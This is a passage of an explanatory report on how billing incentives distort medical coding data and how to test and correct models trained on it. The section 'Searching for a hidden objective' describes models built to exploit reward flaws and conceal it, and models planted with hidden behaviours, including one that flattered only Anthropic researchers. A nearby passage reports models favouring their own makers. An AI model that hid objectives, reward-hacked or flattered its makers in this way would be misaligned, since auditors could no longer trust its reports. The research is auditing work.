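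Analysts can also reverse the test and look for abnormal results without a matching code. This would find Beth, but it would also flag some patients whose doctors had good reasons not to diagnose anything, such as a borderline result that returned to normal.

A hospital that knows which evidence an insurer expects can supply it. Iron tablets and a second blood count are cheap, and ordering them for every woman with the code would make Dee's record pass the third test in the table even though her anemia was no worse. An expensive or risky treatment such as a transfusion is harder to use this way, but most mild cases don't involve one.

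### Comparing groups that should be equally sick

Population comparisons need no judgment about individual charts. Medicare policymakers widely use the Demographic Estimate of Coding Intensity (DECI), whose formula appears in Enache and Rose (2026), *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*:

DECI = (A / B) / (a / b)

Here A and B are the average risk scores in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, and a and b are the averages that demographic information alone would produce. If A is 1.08, a is 0.98, and B and b are both 1.00, then DECI is 1.08 / 0.98 ≈ 1.10, so Medicare Advantage scores are about 10% higher than the members' demographics predict.

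The method attributes that whole 10% to coding, which is right only if people with the same demographics are equally sick in both programs. The coding effect is about 7% if private plan members are 3% sicker than their demographics suggest, and nearly 14% if they are 3% healthier.

Researchers can also work out how much of the gap comes from particular practices. They match private plan members with similar people in traditional Medicare, calculate both groups' risk scores, and then recalculate them without diagnoses that appear only in home assessments or chart reviews. If the private plan average falls from 1.10 to 1.05 while the traditional Medicare average stays at 1.00, those practices account for half the gap. MedPAC's estimate for 2023 was also about half, though it included assessments outside the home.

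Reading the original gap as distortion still requires assuming that the two groups are equally sick. The drop from 1.10 to 1.05 avoids that assumption because it compares the same members with themselves, but it requires another about what would have been recorded without the home assessment. If a member's own doctor would have recorded the heart failure at the next visit anyway, removing the diagnosis overstates the home assessment's effect.

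*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) uses plans' death rates to infer how intensively they code, allowing for the possibility that some plans attract sicker members than others. An insurer can raise its members' risk scores by searching their charts, but the search doesn't change how many of them die. If two plans have similar death rates but one has much higher risk scores, more intensive coding is a plausible reason.

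Using 2014 data, the researchers estimated that coding inflated risk scores by 8.4% on average, weighted by enrollment. The estimates ranged from 3.4% to 12.7% among the eight largest insurers, and from 1.1% to 22.2% among the 20 largest contracts. About 68% of members were in contracts whose inflation exceeded the cut Medicare makes to scores to offset coding.

This method assumes that death rates track the illnesses behind the risk score in the same way everywhere. A plan that keeps sick people alive longer would have a low death rate for its risk scores and could appear to inflate them. The study found higher coding intensity in plans with high star ratings (Medicare's quality grades), in provider-owned plans and in HMOs, which generally limit members to a network of doctors. These plans may have more influence over how doctors write records. But if they also provide better care, the method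 could count some of that benefit as coding. A plan with many patients whose conditions are expensive to treat but seldom fatal could also appear to inflate its risk scores, even if the high scores are justified.

Small plans also have too few deaths to give a reliable death rate. A contract with 100,000 members and a 4% death rate has about 4,000 deaths a year, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 1.6%. At the same rate, a contract with 5,000 members has about 200 deaths, and the chance variation is about 7%, close to the size of the average coding effect.

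The 2014 figures are too old to use for ranking today's insurers. The researchers say their method would work again on data from 2022 onward, when Medicare began basing private plans' risk scores on the insurers' own records of members' visits.

### When new diagnoses appear

Annual averages can't show whether an insurer added diagnoses steadily or all at once after a payment change. Enache and Rose measure timing with survival analysis, which medical researchers normally use to study how long patients live or stay well. Here the "event" is the first appearance of a diagnosis missing from a member's earlier records.

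Let F(t) be the share of members who have received the new code by time t. The estimator adds up the area under this curve:

μ = Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × F(tᵢ)

This is the average time that members spend with the new code before the period ends, counting members who never get it as zero. The measure of coding is μ for private plans minus μ for traditional Medicare. Suppose CMS receives new codes at the end of each quarter:

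| Share of members with the new code | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0.06 quarters, about 5 days |
| Insurer that codes steadily | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 0.12 quarters, about 11 days |
| Insurer that codes early | 6% | 7% | 8% | 8% | 0.21 quarters, about 19 days |

Both insurers end the year at 8%, so an annual count would not show the difference between them. The early one added most of its codes in the first quarter, which could happen if it searched its members' charts as soon as a new formula such as V28 took effect.

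For a disease with several levels of severity, Enache and Rose compare how quickly the most and least severe codes appear. Dementia, for example, has three categories, and CMS pays for only one per member. If private plans add severe dementia codes faster than mild ones, and by a wider margin than traditional Medicare does, they may be moving members into the category that pays more.

Medicare's data don't show which individual codes are upcoded, so Enache and Rose tested their estimators on simulated people. They started with the sets of illnesses that people aged 65 and over had reported in All of Us, a federal research survey. These self-reports depend on memory but much less on billing. They drew a million simulated members for each program from these reports and repeated each scenario 1,000 times.

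In each period, the researchers added a heart arrhythmia code to the records of 20%, 25% or 30% of the private plan members who didn't have one, compared with 5% in traditional Medicare. Separately, they moved people with milder dementia into the severe category. They also deleted up to 15% of the diagnoses in traditional Medicare to imitate under-recording.

The timing estimates rose with the amount of upcoding and changed little when the researchers deleted diagnoses from traditional Medicare. A simplified version of DECI, which compares the average number of conditions per person, barely changed as upcoding increased, because the researchers had upcoded only two of 115 categories. It rose when they deleted more diagnoses. Analysts who rely on a national ratio could therefore miss heavy upcoding of a single disease and mistake missing codes in traditional Medicare for upcoding in private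 plans.

However, this was an easy test. Few insurers could add an arrhythmia code to a fifth of the members who lack one and go unnoticed. The deletions were also spread across all 115 categories, so each disease lost few cases. In real records, doctors may leave out some diseases much more often than others.

To correct for under-recording, Enache and Rose measure how often conditions that should persist from one year to the next disappear from traditional Medicare's records. If 10% disappear, they add 10 percentage points to traditional Medicare's curve. But the formula adds the same amount for common and rare diseases, so in the example above, where only 1% to 4% of people had the new code, it would make traditional Medicare look like the more intensive coder.

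The estimates also fell in the second period even though the simulated insurers kept upcoding at the same rate. An insurer that gives the code to 30% of eligible members in one period has 70% left to code, and 30% of those is 21% of the original group. Anyone who used the method to judge a reform could mistake that decline for evidence that the reform had worked.

Real data would include members who change plans, late or missing claims, and differences in health that the estimators don't yet adjust for. An insurer with older members might record more new arrhythmias without any upcoding. Audited charts would be the most useful addition, because researchers could then check whether the diagnoses with the highest estimates also have the most unsupported codes. Enache and Rose suggest using the estimates to decide which diagnoses to study further.

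### How audits can move the distortion

Once an insurer or CMS uses one of these methods to cut payments, hospitals have a reason to change their behavior. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Medi-Sim, a simulation of a hospital. The patients are synthetic and the researchers didn't calibrate the simulation to a real hospital, so its results show how distortion could move, but not how much in practice.

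Each simulated patient has a true complexity, which determines the care they need, and a coded complexity, which determines the payment. Treatment teams can exaggerate the code, turn patients away, delay them, change how much effort they put into each case, or ration scarce resources. In simplified form, the program scores each possible code as

score = weight on profit × extra payment − chance of audit × penalty rate × extra payment − reluctance × exaggeration

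and generally favors the code with the highest score. More frequent audits increase the second term, and at some point exaggeration no longer pays. But a complex patient still costs as much to treat as before, and the team still cares about profit. It can protect its margin by accepting more of the simple cases and fewer of the complex ones.

When profit and patients' health had equal weight, teams exaggerated about 8% of codes and turned away 15.7% of complex patients but only 0.2% of simple ones. When audits prevented exaggerated coding, the selection of low-complexity patients more than doubled. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the codes would have missed this increase and judged the audits a success.

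Wang, Xu and colleagues then had a language model edit the simulated hospital's rules to improve them. The best set ended upcoding. Compared with a profit-seeking set, it cut the share of patients turned away from 6.8% to 3.3% and kept about three-quarters of the funds. So in the simulation, a hospital could end upcoding without making complex patients worse off. One of the starting sets had already ended upcoding and kept nearly as much money, so the search mainly reduced refusals. The language model could also change parts of the rules for how the teams responded. A real administrator can't rewrite how doctors and coders respond, so a real hospital might not get the same result.

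If real hospitals responded to audits as the simulated ones did, their later records would have more accurate codes but fewer complex patients, so a model trained on those records would have fewer examples of the patients who are hardest to treat. To detect the missing patients, an auditor would need to track refusals, transfers and waiting times as well as codes.

CMS will stop counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews toward most members' 2027 payments. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS actuaries expected the January 2026 proposal to save more than $7 billion in 2027, and Mondaq's *Ready for 2027* predicts that the final version will significantly affect many plans' finances. Researchers could compare the plans that lose the most money with those that lose little, and check whether the first group starts adding more diagnoses at visits or enrolling healthier members.

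### Which methods can identify a doubtful record

To clean a training set, a developer needs to know which records are doubtful. Most of the evidence on payment-driven coding comes from methods that can't provide that:

| Method | Result | Can it flag one patient's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of documentation | Whether the chart supports the code | Yes, for the charts that auditors read |
| Audit against clinical criteria | Whether the patient appears to have the condition | Yes, for the charts that reviewers read |
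| Discordance test | Whether the expected test result or treatment is missing | Yes, for every record with the necessary data, but with errors |
| Risk-score comparison | Average excess for a program or insurer | No |
| Removal of home-assessment and chart-review diagnoses | Share of the excess from each source | No, though it can identify a code's source |
| Death-rate comparison | Average excess for a plan or insurer | No |
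| Timing estimates | Diagnoses that an insurer adds unusually early or often | No |

An average excess in coding doesn't show which codes are unsupported, so a developer can't correct the records by deleting the surplus at random. Suppose an insurer's records contain 1,100 codes for a disease when a comparison group in traditional Medicare suggests there should be 1,000. Even if exactly 100 of the codes are unsupported, deleting 100 at random would remove about nine unsupported codes and 91 valid ones. The surplus may even consist entirely of true diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out.

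Discordance tests cover far more records than auditors can read, but their flags are unreliable on their own. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 anemia codes are unsupported, and a test flags 80% of those and 15% of the valid codes. It flags 800 unsupported codes and 1,350 valid ones, so only 37% of its flags are correct. Clinical reviewers could estimate these error rates by reading random samples of flagged and unflagged charts.

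The valid codes that a treatment-based test flags also differ from the ones it passes, because they belong to patients who had the disease but didn't get the expected treatment. A developer who deleted all the flagged codes would remove those patients' diagnoses from the training data, including those of women with untreated anemia.

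## Testing whether a trained model has picked up payment objectives

Payment rules can distort health records, but a model trained on those records may learn only part of the distortion. A developer can also add a payment objective that was never in the records. Researchers therefore have to test the model itself to find out whether it has picked up payment objectives. They have run some of these tests on medical models, while others are only proposals.

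### Label error and payment objectives

Suppose two coding tools produce the same bills, both adding D62, the anemia code, to charts like Dee's, which don't support it. One tool learned a label error because its developer trained it on old bills in which coders had often added the code. The other learned a payment objective because its developer rewarded it for revenue.

The difference matters when prices change, because only the revenue-trained tool responds to them directly. We can write the probability q that a tool adds a code as

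q = α + β × (clinical support) + γ × (past coding rate) + δ × (extra payment)

where α is a constant. Label error appears in γ, because the tool adds the code when past coders did. A payment objective appears in δ, meaning that extra payment makes a code more likely even when clinical support and coding history are the same. Ordinary charts are a poor guide to which one is at work, since coders have often billed well-paid codes more because they pay well. Researchers need cases where the price and the habit point in different directions.

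Some apparent coding errors are differences in style. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes. The teams agreed on 73% of codes, and on only 77% after clinical coders removed every code they considered indefensible. The researchers call the systematic part of such disagreement coding style and score it on ten scales. One scale runs from billing the lowest defensible visit level to billing the highest supportable one.

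When Shing and colleagues described a dataset's usual coding style to a language model, its F1 score for diagnosis codes rose by 15 to 26 points on four outpatient datasets but didn't improve on hospital stays. A tool could therefore bill the highest supportable level every time and bring in more money without making an error that an auditor could identify. The researchers did not study what causes coding style and don't attribute it to payment.

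### Changing the payer and nothing else

In a paired-case test, researchers give a model two versions of a case that differ only in one detail that shouldn't affect the answer. To look for a payment objective, they could change the patient's insurer, the payment rule or the model's stated employer, then count how often the diagnosis, code or advice changes.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used insurance status to run this test on medical models. They had ten models rate the urgency of 352 visits to a children's emergency department on a five-level scale, first from the clinical facts alone and then with one added line, such as the child's insurance. The prompt included an instruction to ignore insurance and other nonclinical details.

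The detailed results cover Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, and a version that the researchers had fine-tuned for this task, largely on nurses' urgency ratings:

| Added line | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Fine-tuned model: less urgent | Fine-tuned model: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
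| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

Adding almost any line to the record, including one that the child spoke English, changed some ratings. Adding "No insurance" had about the same effect. Adding commercial insurance had a larger effect and made both models rate children as less urgent.

These models react to the payer, but probably not because of a payment objective. In the original model, mentioning stable housing or a regular primary care doctor had nearly the same effect as mentioning commercial insurance. The model seems to have treated signs of a secure life as signs of a milder illness.

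Fine-tuning made the model more consistent without making it ignore new information. It rated every child as more urgent when the added line said the child was having a seizure. A paired test needs this check because a model that ignored every added line would look unbiased.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on three Chinese language models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025). In two of 19 cases, the models ranked the correct main diagnosis significantly higher when the patient had insurance. The models also referred uninsured patients to other hospitals more often. They may have learned this from what happens to uninsured people, without learning to protect a hospital's income.

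Changes like these are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the researchers could not conclude that the model was especially sensitive to gender. When they reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

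For a payer test, the quantity of interest would be

excess effect = average change after switching the payer − average change after an equally large paraphrase

Yang and colleagues recommend measuring changes in the model's probabilities as well as in its final answers. If the probability of adding a code falls from 95% to 85%, the bill stays the same, but the payer has still affected the model. They also recommend checking the direction of the changes, since a payment objective should push codes toward higher payment and not just make them less stable.

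Repeating the same prompt is not an adequate baseline, because a model can answer it consistently and still change its answer when someone rewords the question. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 11 of 12 models gave the same answer all ten times a prompt was repeated in at least half of the clinical cases.

One proposed test for coding tools would label one copy of a chart "traditional Medicare" and another copy "Medicare Advantage", then count the diagnoses the tool assigns to each that raise a risk score. Even if the tool assigned clearly more of them to the Medicare Advantage copy, that would not establish a payment objective, because a model that only imitated past records could do the same.

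### Telling a model whom it works for

In the best-known comparison of this kind, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age and asked it to respond separately as his doctor, his insurer and his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when responding as a pediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for denying the treatment when responding as an insurance representative.

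The boy's growth hormone level was below the usual US cutoff but above the one used in many other countries, so a reasonable specialist could have argued for either answer. Yu and colleagues used this single example to show that users can steer a model toward different values. GPT-4 adopted the interest that the prompt assigned to it, so we can learn little from its answers about whether training had given it a payment objective.

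Coding models also follow instructions of this kind. Shing and colleagues told their model to code as aggressively as possible on all ten style scales, and on one outpatient dataset its F1 score for procedure and visit codes fell from 60 to 6. They changed all ten instructions at once and did not calculate payments, so we can't tell how much revenue asking for high visit levels alone would add.

Researchers could test whether an objective comes from the prompt or from training by removing the instruction or adding one that counteracts it. Outside medicine, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that tended to recommend sponsored products. A short request from the user removed the effect in all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. If a coding tool still tended to choose higher-paying codes under neutral instructions, its training would be a more likely cause.

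A model may also favor a company without being told to. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models on 206 negative news stories about the seven companies that made them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to discuss their own company's controversies more favorably than other models did. The study doesn't establish why. A similar test in medicine, so far only proposed, would give the same charts to tools built for hospitals and tools built for insurers.

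Asking the model whether payment had influenced it would be simpler, but its answer would be weak evidence. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements of patients' preferences to two cases and asked four models for treatment advice. The models always reported that they had taken the preferences into account, but on average their ratings of how aggressive the treatment should be moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

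### Errors that lean toward higher payment

An auditor can also look at the direction of a tool's mistakes. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases and find 100 errors. Seventy of them overbill by $2,000 each, and 30 underbill by $1,500 each:

(70 × $2,000 − 30 × $1,500) / 1,000 = $95 per case

A coding tool that is 90% accurate and brings in an extra $95 per case does not necessarily favor higher payment, because the result depends on which cases it coded. If 700 cases belong in a low payment tier and 300 in a high one, a tool that gets 10% of each group wrong will make 70 errors upward and 30 downward. A case in the lowest tier can only move up, so when most cases belong there, random errors raise total payment.

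The auditor should therefore compare error rates within each tier. If each tier had 500 cases, the same errors would mean that the tool overbilled 14% of the low-tier cases and underbilled only 6% of the high-tier ones, which would be a real bias toward overbilling. That bias could still come from past coders who had the same bias, or from a developer who penalized missed codes more heavily than extra ones.

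A study of treatment advice for brain aneurysms shows the same difficulty. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with a team of specialists on 67 cases. Under every framing of the question, ChatGPT recommended treatment when the specialists preferred observation significantly more often than it recommended observation when they preferred treatment.

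But the specialists had chosen observation for nearly three-quarters of the patients. If a model had the same error rate in both groups, 19 disagreements, the most that any model had, would split into about 14 in favor of treatment and 5 against it. So some of ChatGPT's lean toward treatment could come from the mix of cases. Claude showed no significant lean on the same patients, but with so few disagreements, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

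A better baseline for billing would be a set of codes that don't affect payment but are as common and as hard to assign as those that do. If a tool adds unsupported codes more often when they increase payment than when they don't, the mix of cases or a general tendency to overcode would not explain the difference well. This comparison is a proposal, and it would also need to account for how often past coders billed each code.

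Even a small bias toward higher billing could matter if many hospitals use the same model, because their errors would add up instead of canceling out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that hospitals' tools could together push bills up while insurers' tools, trained on the resulting claims, learn to deny more of them. Testing either side's tool alone would miss this interaction. The argument is theoretical, and its evidence comes from simulated financial markets.

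### When a code's price changes

By studying a change in Medicare's rules that left the patients much the same, Dafny showed that hospitals respond to prices. Researchers could test models in the same way. For example, angina stopped counting toward the Medicare Advantage risk score when V28 replaced V24, but the disease did not change.

One proposed test compares a model trained on records from before a change with one trained on records from after it. Both models read the same charts. The researchers track codes that lost their value alongside similar codes that kept it, and do the same for the human coders whose bills supplied the training labels. The numbers here are invented:

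| Share of charts with the code | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, codes that lost their value | 12% | 6% | −6 points |
| Model, codes that kept it | 10% | 9% | −1 point |
| Coders, codes that lost their value | 12% | 8% | −4 points |
| Coders, codes that kept it | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

The model's use of the codes that lost their value fell by 5 points more than its use of the other codes. For the coders, the difference was 3 points. Imitating the coders can explain 3 of the model's 5 points, and the other 2 may reflect a payment objective. Reinforcement learning can exaggerate coders' habits, so the researchers would need to rule out that explanation. They would also need to avoid codes whose official guidance changed at about the same time, as it did for heart failure in 2017.

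Researchers could run a faster test on a single model by giving it the same chart twice, each time with a different invented price list. A code would raise payment on one list and lower it on the other. Past coding habits can't explain a difference between the two answers, because the model has never seen either list. This is the clearest way to tell a payment objective from label error, but it can miss an objective. A tool that learned to favor certain codes under last year's prices might keep favoring them under both lists.

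Developers could check for payment objectives by looking at what they rewarded in training. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that clinicians' decisions to override an AI recommendation are useful training data, but give the wrong signal when contracts pay by the service or reward coding. The paper doesn't test this. A developer could train one copy of a model on overrides made under such contracts and another on overrides made under contracts that pay for patients' outcomes, then compare the copies on the same charts.

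### Looking inside the model

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. If a model for anemia after childbirth relied heavily on the hospital's identity, local coding habits could be the reason, but so could differences between the hospitals' patients. Attribution is less useful for text, because a coding tool should rely on the phrase "acute blood loss anemia" when it assigns D62, whether the doctor wrote the phrase for Ruth or accepted it from a prompt for Dee.

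A probe is a small model that researchers train on another model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They could train one to predict whether a code raises payment. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about payment, but the model may not use that information to choose codes. NYUTron could predict insurers' denials from admission notes, so a good model of clinical text probably contains some information about payment even if it has no payment objective.

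To test whether the model uses the information, researchers could alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the codes change. If higher-paying codes became more common while equally well-supported codes with no effect on payment did not, that would be much stronger evidence of a payment objective. Using probes this way to look for payment objectives is a proposal.

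### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have tried to find objectives deliberately planted in a model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a language model for an objective they had not been told about. The model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

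Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery, self-promotion and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They produced 56 models by varying the training methods used to plant each behavior and to stop the model from admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

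The agent's guesses included a correct one in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The most successful tool, which had the model continue many unfinished texts, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that inspected the model's activations helped in some cases but did worse than the best prompting tools. The average across all tools was only 22.2% for the hardest group of models.

Behaviors that appeared only in certain situations could be especially hard to find. One model always gave positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and the agent rarely noticed this through ordinary conversation. An auditor could similarly miss a coding tool that overcoded for only one insurer.

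A billing habit learned from records may be harder to find than any of these planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behavior narrowly and explicitly, which tends to change a small, recognizable part of a model's internals. A model could instead pick up a billing habit from millions of notes that also taught it medicine. The habit might involve hundreds of codes, vary between hospitals and often produce the right answer. Researchers may also have no otherwise identical model without the habit for comparison.

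The effect on each code could also be small. If a habit raised a code's use from 10% to 12% of charts, researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 3,800 charts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Comparing paired cases would generally take fewer charts, because each chart serves as its own comparison.

Auditors of medical models have one advantage over the teams in these experiments, which had to work out what behavior to look for. Payment rules are public, so an auditor can list the codes that raise payment and test the model on those codes directly.

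## Correcting the data and the training target

A developer who finds that billing has distorted a model can change what the model predicts, correct the recorded diagnoses, clean the text, or change the reward. Changing what the model predicts is the most thorough fix, because a model can't copy billing codes that aren't among its labels, but it requires data that most hospitals don't have.

Few corrections have reached patients. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of bias in models built on health records. Fifteen of the studies tried to correct the bias, and 12 of those reported better performance, but nobody had put any of the models into use. Measured performance can also mislead, because a corrected model may look worse than the original if the test labels contain the same distortion as the training labels.

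### Replacing the diagnosis code

For a disease that doctors define by a measurement, the developer can train on the measurement. Testing everyone, as UK Biobank did, is rarely possible, so Jeong and colleagues also tried training a logistic regression model on the results of a random tenth of participants. For anemia, a model trained on everyone's recorded diagnoses found 56.8 cases per 1,000 tests, the model trained on a tenth of participants found 66.1, and one trained on everyone's blood results found 73.3. Testing a tenth of the people therefore gave more than half of the improvement from testing everyone. For kidney disease it gave no improvement, probably because the tenth included only about 50 people with an unrecorded case.

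The tenth has to be random, since ordinary test results leave out the people nobody thought to test.

Sepsis has no decisive test, but researchers can define it by a combination of tests and treatment. According to *Sepsis in silico*, US hospitals coded sepsis increasingly often in the years before 2017, while codes for the infections that usually cause it stayed level or fell. Greater awareness and financial incentives may both have contributed. A CDC-funded group then introduced a definition that requires a blood culture, four days of antibiotics and signs of organ failure. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* applied a similar definition to 13.5 million hospital episodes and found that sepsis still became 2.8% more common each year from 2009 to 2018. Some of the growth in sepsis codes elsewhere may therefore be real, although doctors in Hong Kong could also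 have started ordering more cultures.

Many other diagnoses have no such measure. Doctors diagnose depression, migraine and most chronic pain mainly from what patients tell them. Whether an injury counts as self-harm depends on intent. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* that coders often record an injury as accidental when the chart leaves the intent unclear. Severity wording such as "acute on chronic" also depends partly on a doctor's judgment.

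For these conditions, clinicians can read the charts and decide who has the disease. *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (2020) reports an expert review of a model's 50 most confident predictions among those that contradicted the diagnosis codes. The experts judged 37 of them correct. The share would probably be lower among less confident predictions, but a developer who trusted the codes would have penalized the model for all 50.

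Chart review is slow, though. *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop* (2022) started with 58,976 intensive care admissions, but clinicians labeled only a small subset because labeling them all wasn't feasible. *RELEAP* tries to reduce the work by choosing which charts clinicians should review.

When clinicians read only some charts, the developer has to allow for how those charts were chosen. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and clinicians review 200 of the flagged charts and 100 of the others. They find five cases among the unflagged charts they review. Each of those 100 charts represents 90 unflagged patients, so the model probably missed about 450 cases. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) covers this kind of partial review. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes,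 which is doubtful for borderline charts like Dee's.

Developers can also use a health outcome as the training target. To predict severe bleeding after childbirth, they could use measured blood loss, as Cahoon and colleagues did. Deaths are hard to upcode, but the outcome has to fit the model's purpose. Predicting deaths or transfusions would not help much in finding women like Ruth, who need iron and a repeat blood count.

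Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% under the first model, 21.0% under the second and 26.7% under the third. The third model was somewhat worse than the first at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the first model.

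The manufacturer of the commercial algorithm then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The new target cut that excess by 84%, using the same patients and inputs.

The researchers counted chronic conditions from recorded diagnoses, which billing can still affect. As a separate check on illness, they used blood pressure and lab results, which would be harder for billing to influence.

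### Requiring several sources to agree

If no single measure is good enough, the developer can count a patient as a case only when several kinds of evidence agree. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 new mothers have anemia. Of those 1,000, 60% have the code, 70% have a prescription for iron and 90% have a low hemoglobin on record. Among the 9,000 without anemia, the shares are 5%, 10% and 1%. If the three kinds of evidence are independent of one another, the possible rules give these results:

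| Rule | Real cases found | False cases included |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 600 | 450 |
| Any two of code, iron and low hemoglobin | 834 | 58 |
| All three | 378 | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring any two of the three finds more real cases than using the code alone, because it includes women like Beth, who had a low hemoglobin and iron tablets but no code. With a hemoglobin cutoff of 10, this rule would count Ruth, Carol, Beth and Erin as cases and leave out Dee. Requiring all three removes nearly every false case but misses more than 60% of the women who have anemia, including Beth.

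Pieces of evidence in real records are not independent. A prompt that leads a doctor to add the code may also lead the doctor to order iron, so a false diagnosis can have two pieces of supporting evidence and pass the two-source rule.

Raising a model's cutoff involves the same trade-off. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping with Internally Assessable Performance (PhIAP)* (2019) describes models for identifying patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. For one model, raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the estimated share of flagged patients who had the disease from 65% to 83%, but lowered the share of cases found from 89% to 79%. By those estimates, for every 100 real cases, the higher cutoff removed about 30 false positives and missed ten more real cases. Chart review suggested a smaller increase in the share of flagged patients who had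 the disease, from 74% to 80%.

Like discordance tests, strict rules tend to drop patients with mild or untreated disease, so a model trained on the remaining cases may be poor at recognizing such patients.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled cases

A developer who has only the codes can try to correct for missing codes mathematically. Records rarely state that a patient doesn't have a disease, and *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* points out that there is no billing code for not having one. Positive-unlabeled learning therefore treats patients with the code as cases and everyone else as unknown, whereas ordinary training would treat everyone else as healthy.

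The simplest version assumes that everyone with the disease has the same probability, c, of having it recorded. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) credits Charles Elkan and Keith Noto with formalizing this idea. It also assumes that nobody without the disease has the code. With D for the disease, R for a recorded diagnosis and X for what the model can use about the patient, this gives

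P(R | X) = c × P(D | X)

and therefore

P(D | X) = P(R | X) / c

If a model predicts a 6% chance of a code and doctors record 60% of cases, the patient's risk of having the disease is 10%.

Dividing every prediction by the same number can't change the order of the patients, so it can't repair a model that ranks them wrongly. Suppose there are two groups of equal size:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
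| True risk | 10% | 20% |
| Share of cases recorded | 80% | 30% |
| Predicted chance of a code | 8% | 6% |
| Risk after dividing by the overall recording rate, 47% | 17% | 13% |
| Risk after dividing by the group's own recording rate | 10% | 20% |

The constant correction still ranks the healthier group first. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) reports that wrongly assuming a constant rate makes a classifier perform worse. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* lists coding bias as one reason the assumption often fails in practice.

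Some methods let the recording rate vary between patients, but they need outside information or a further assumption, because the codes alone can't distinguish a low risk of disease from a low chance of recording it. A 6% code rate could mean that 20% of patients have the disease and doctors record 30% of cases, or that 10% have it and doctors record 60%.

### Why upcoding breaks the correction

*Phenotyping with Positive Unlabelled Learning for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2022) states the other assumption, that patients without the disease have zero probability of receiving the code. Upcoding violates this assumption. At the first of the two invented hospitals, staff gave the code to 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and 60 of the 900 without it, so 15% of all patients had the code. Dividing 15% by the 90% recording rate gives 16.7%, which is further from the true rate of 10%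 than the uncorrected figure.

A correct formula has to include the rate of unsupported codes, u, as well as the recording propensity, s:

P(D | X) = (P(R | X) − u) / (s − u) = (15% − 6.7%) / (90% − 6.7%) ≈ 10%

The codes aren't enough to work out s or u either. A 15% code rate would also fit a hospital with perfect coding where 15% of patients have the disease, or one where 25% have it and staff record 60% of cases.

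In *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2016) prove more generally that if the labeled cases include an unknown share of false ones, many different disease rates fit the same data. They obtain a single rate by assuming that people with and without the disease differ as much as the data allow. They also assume that the falsely labeled people resemble everyone else without the disease. That assumption probably fails for upcoding, which is more likely to affect a borderline patient like Dee than a woman whose blood count never fell.

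### Corrections tested against blood results and charts

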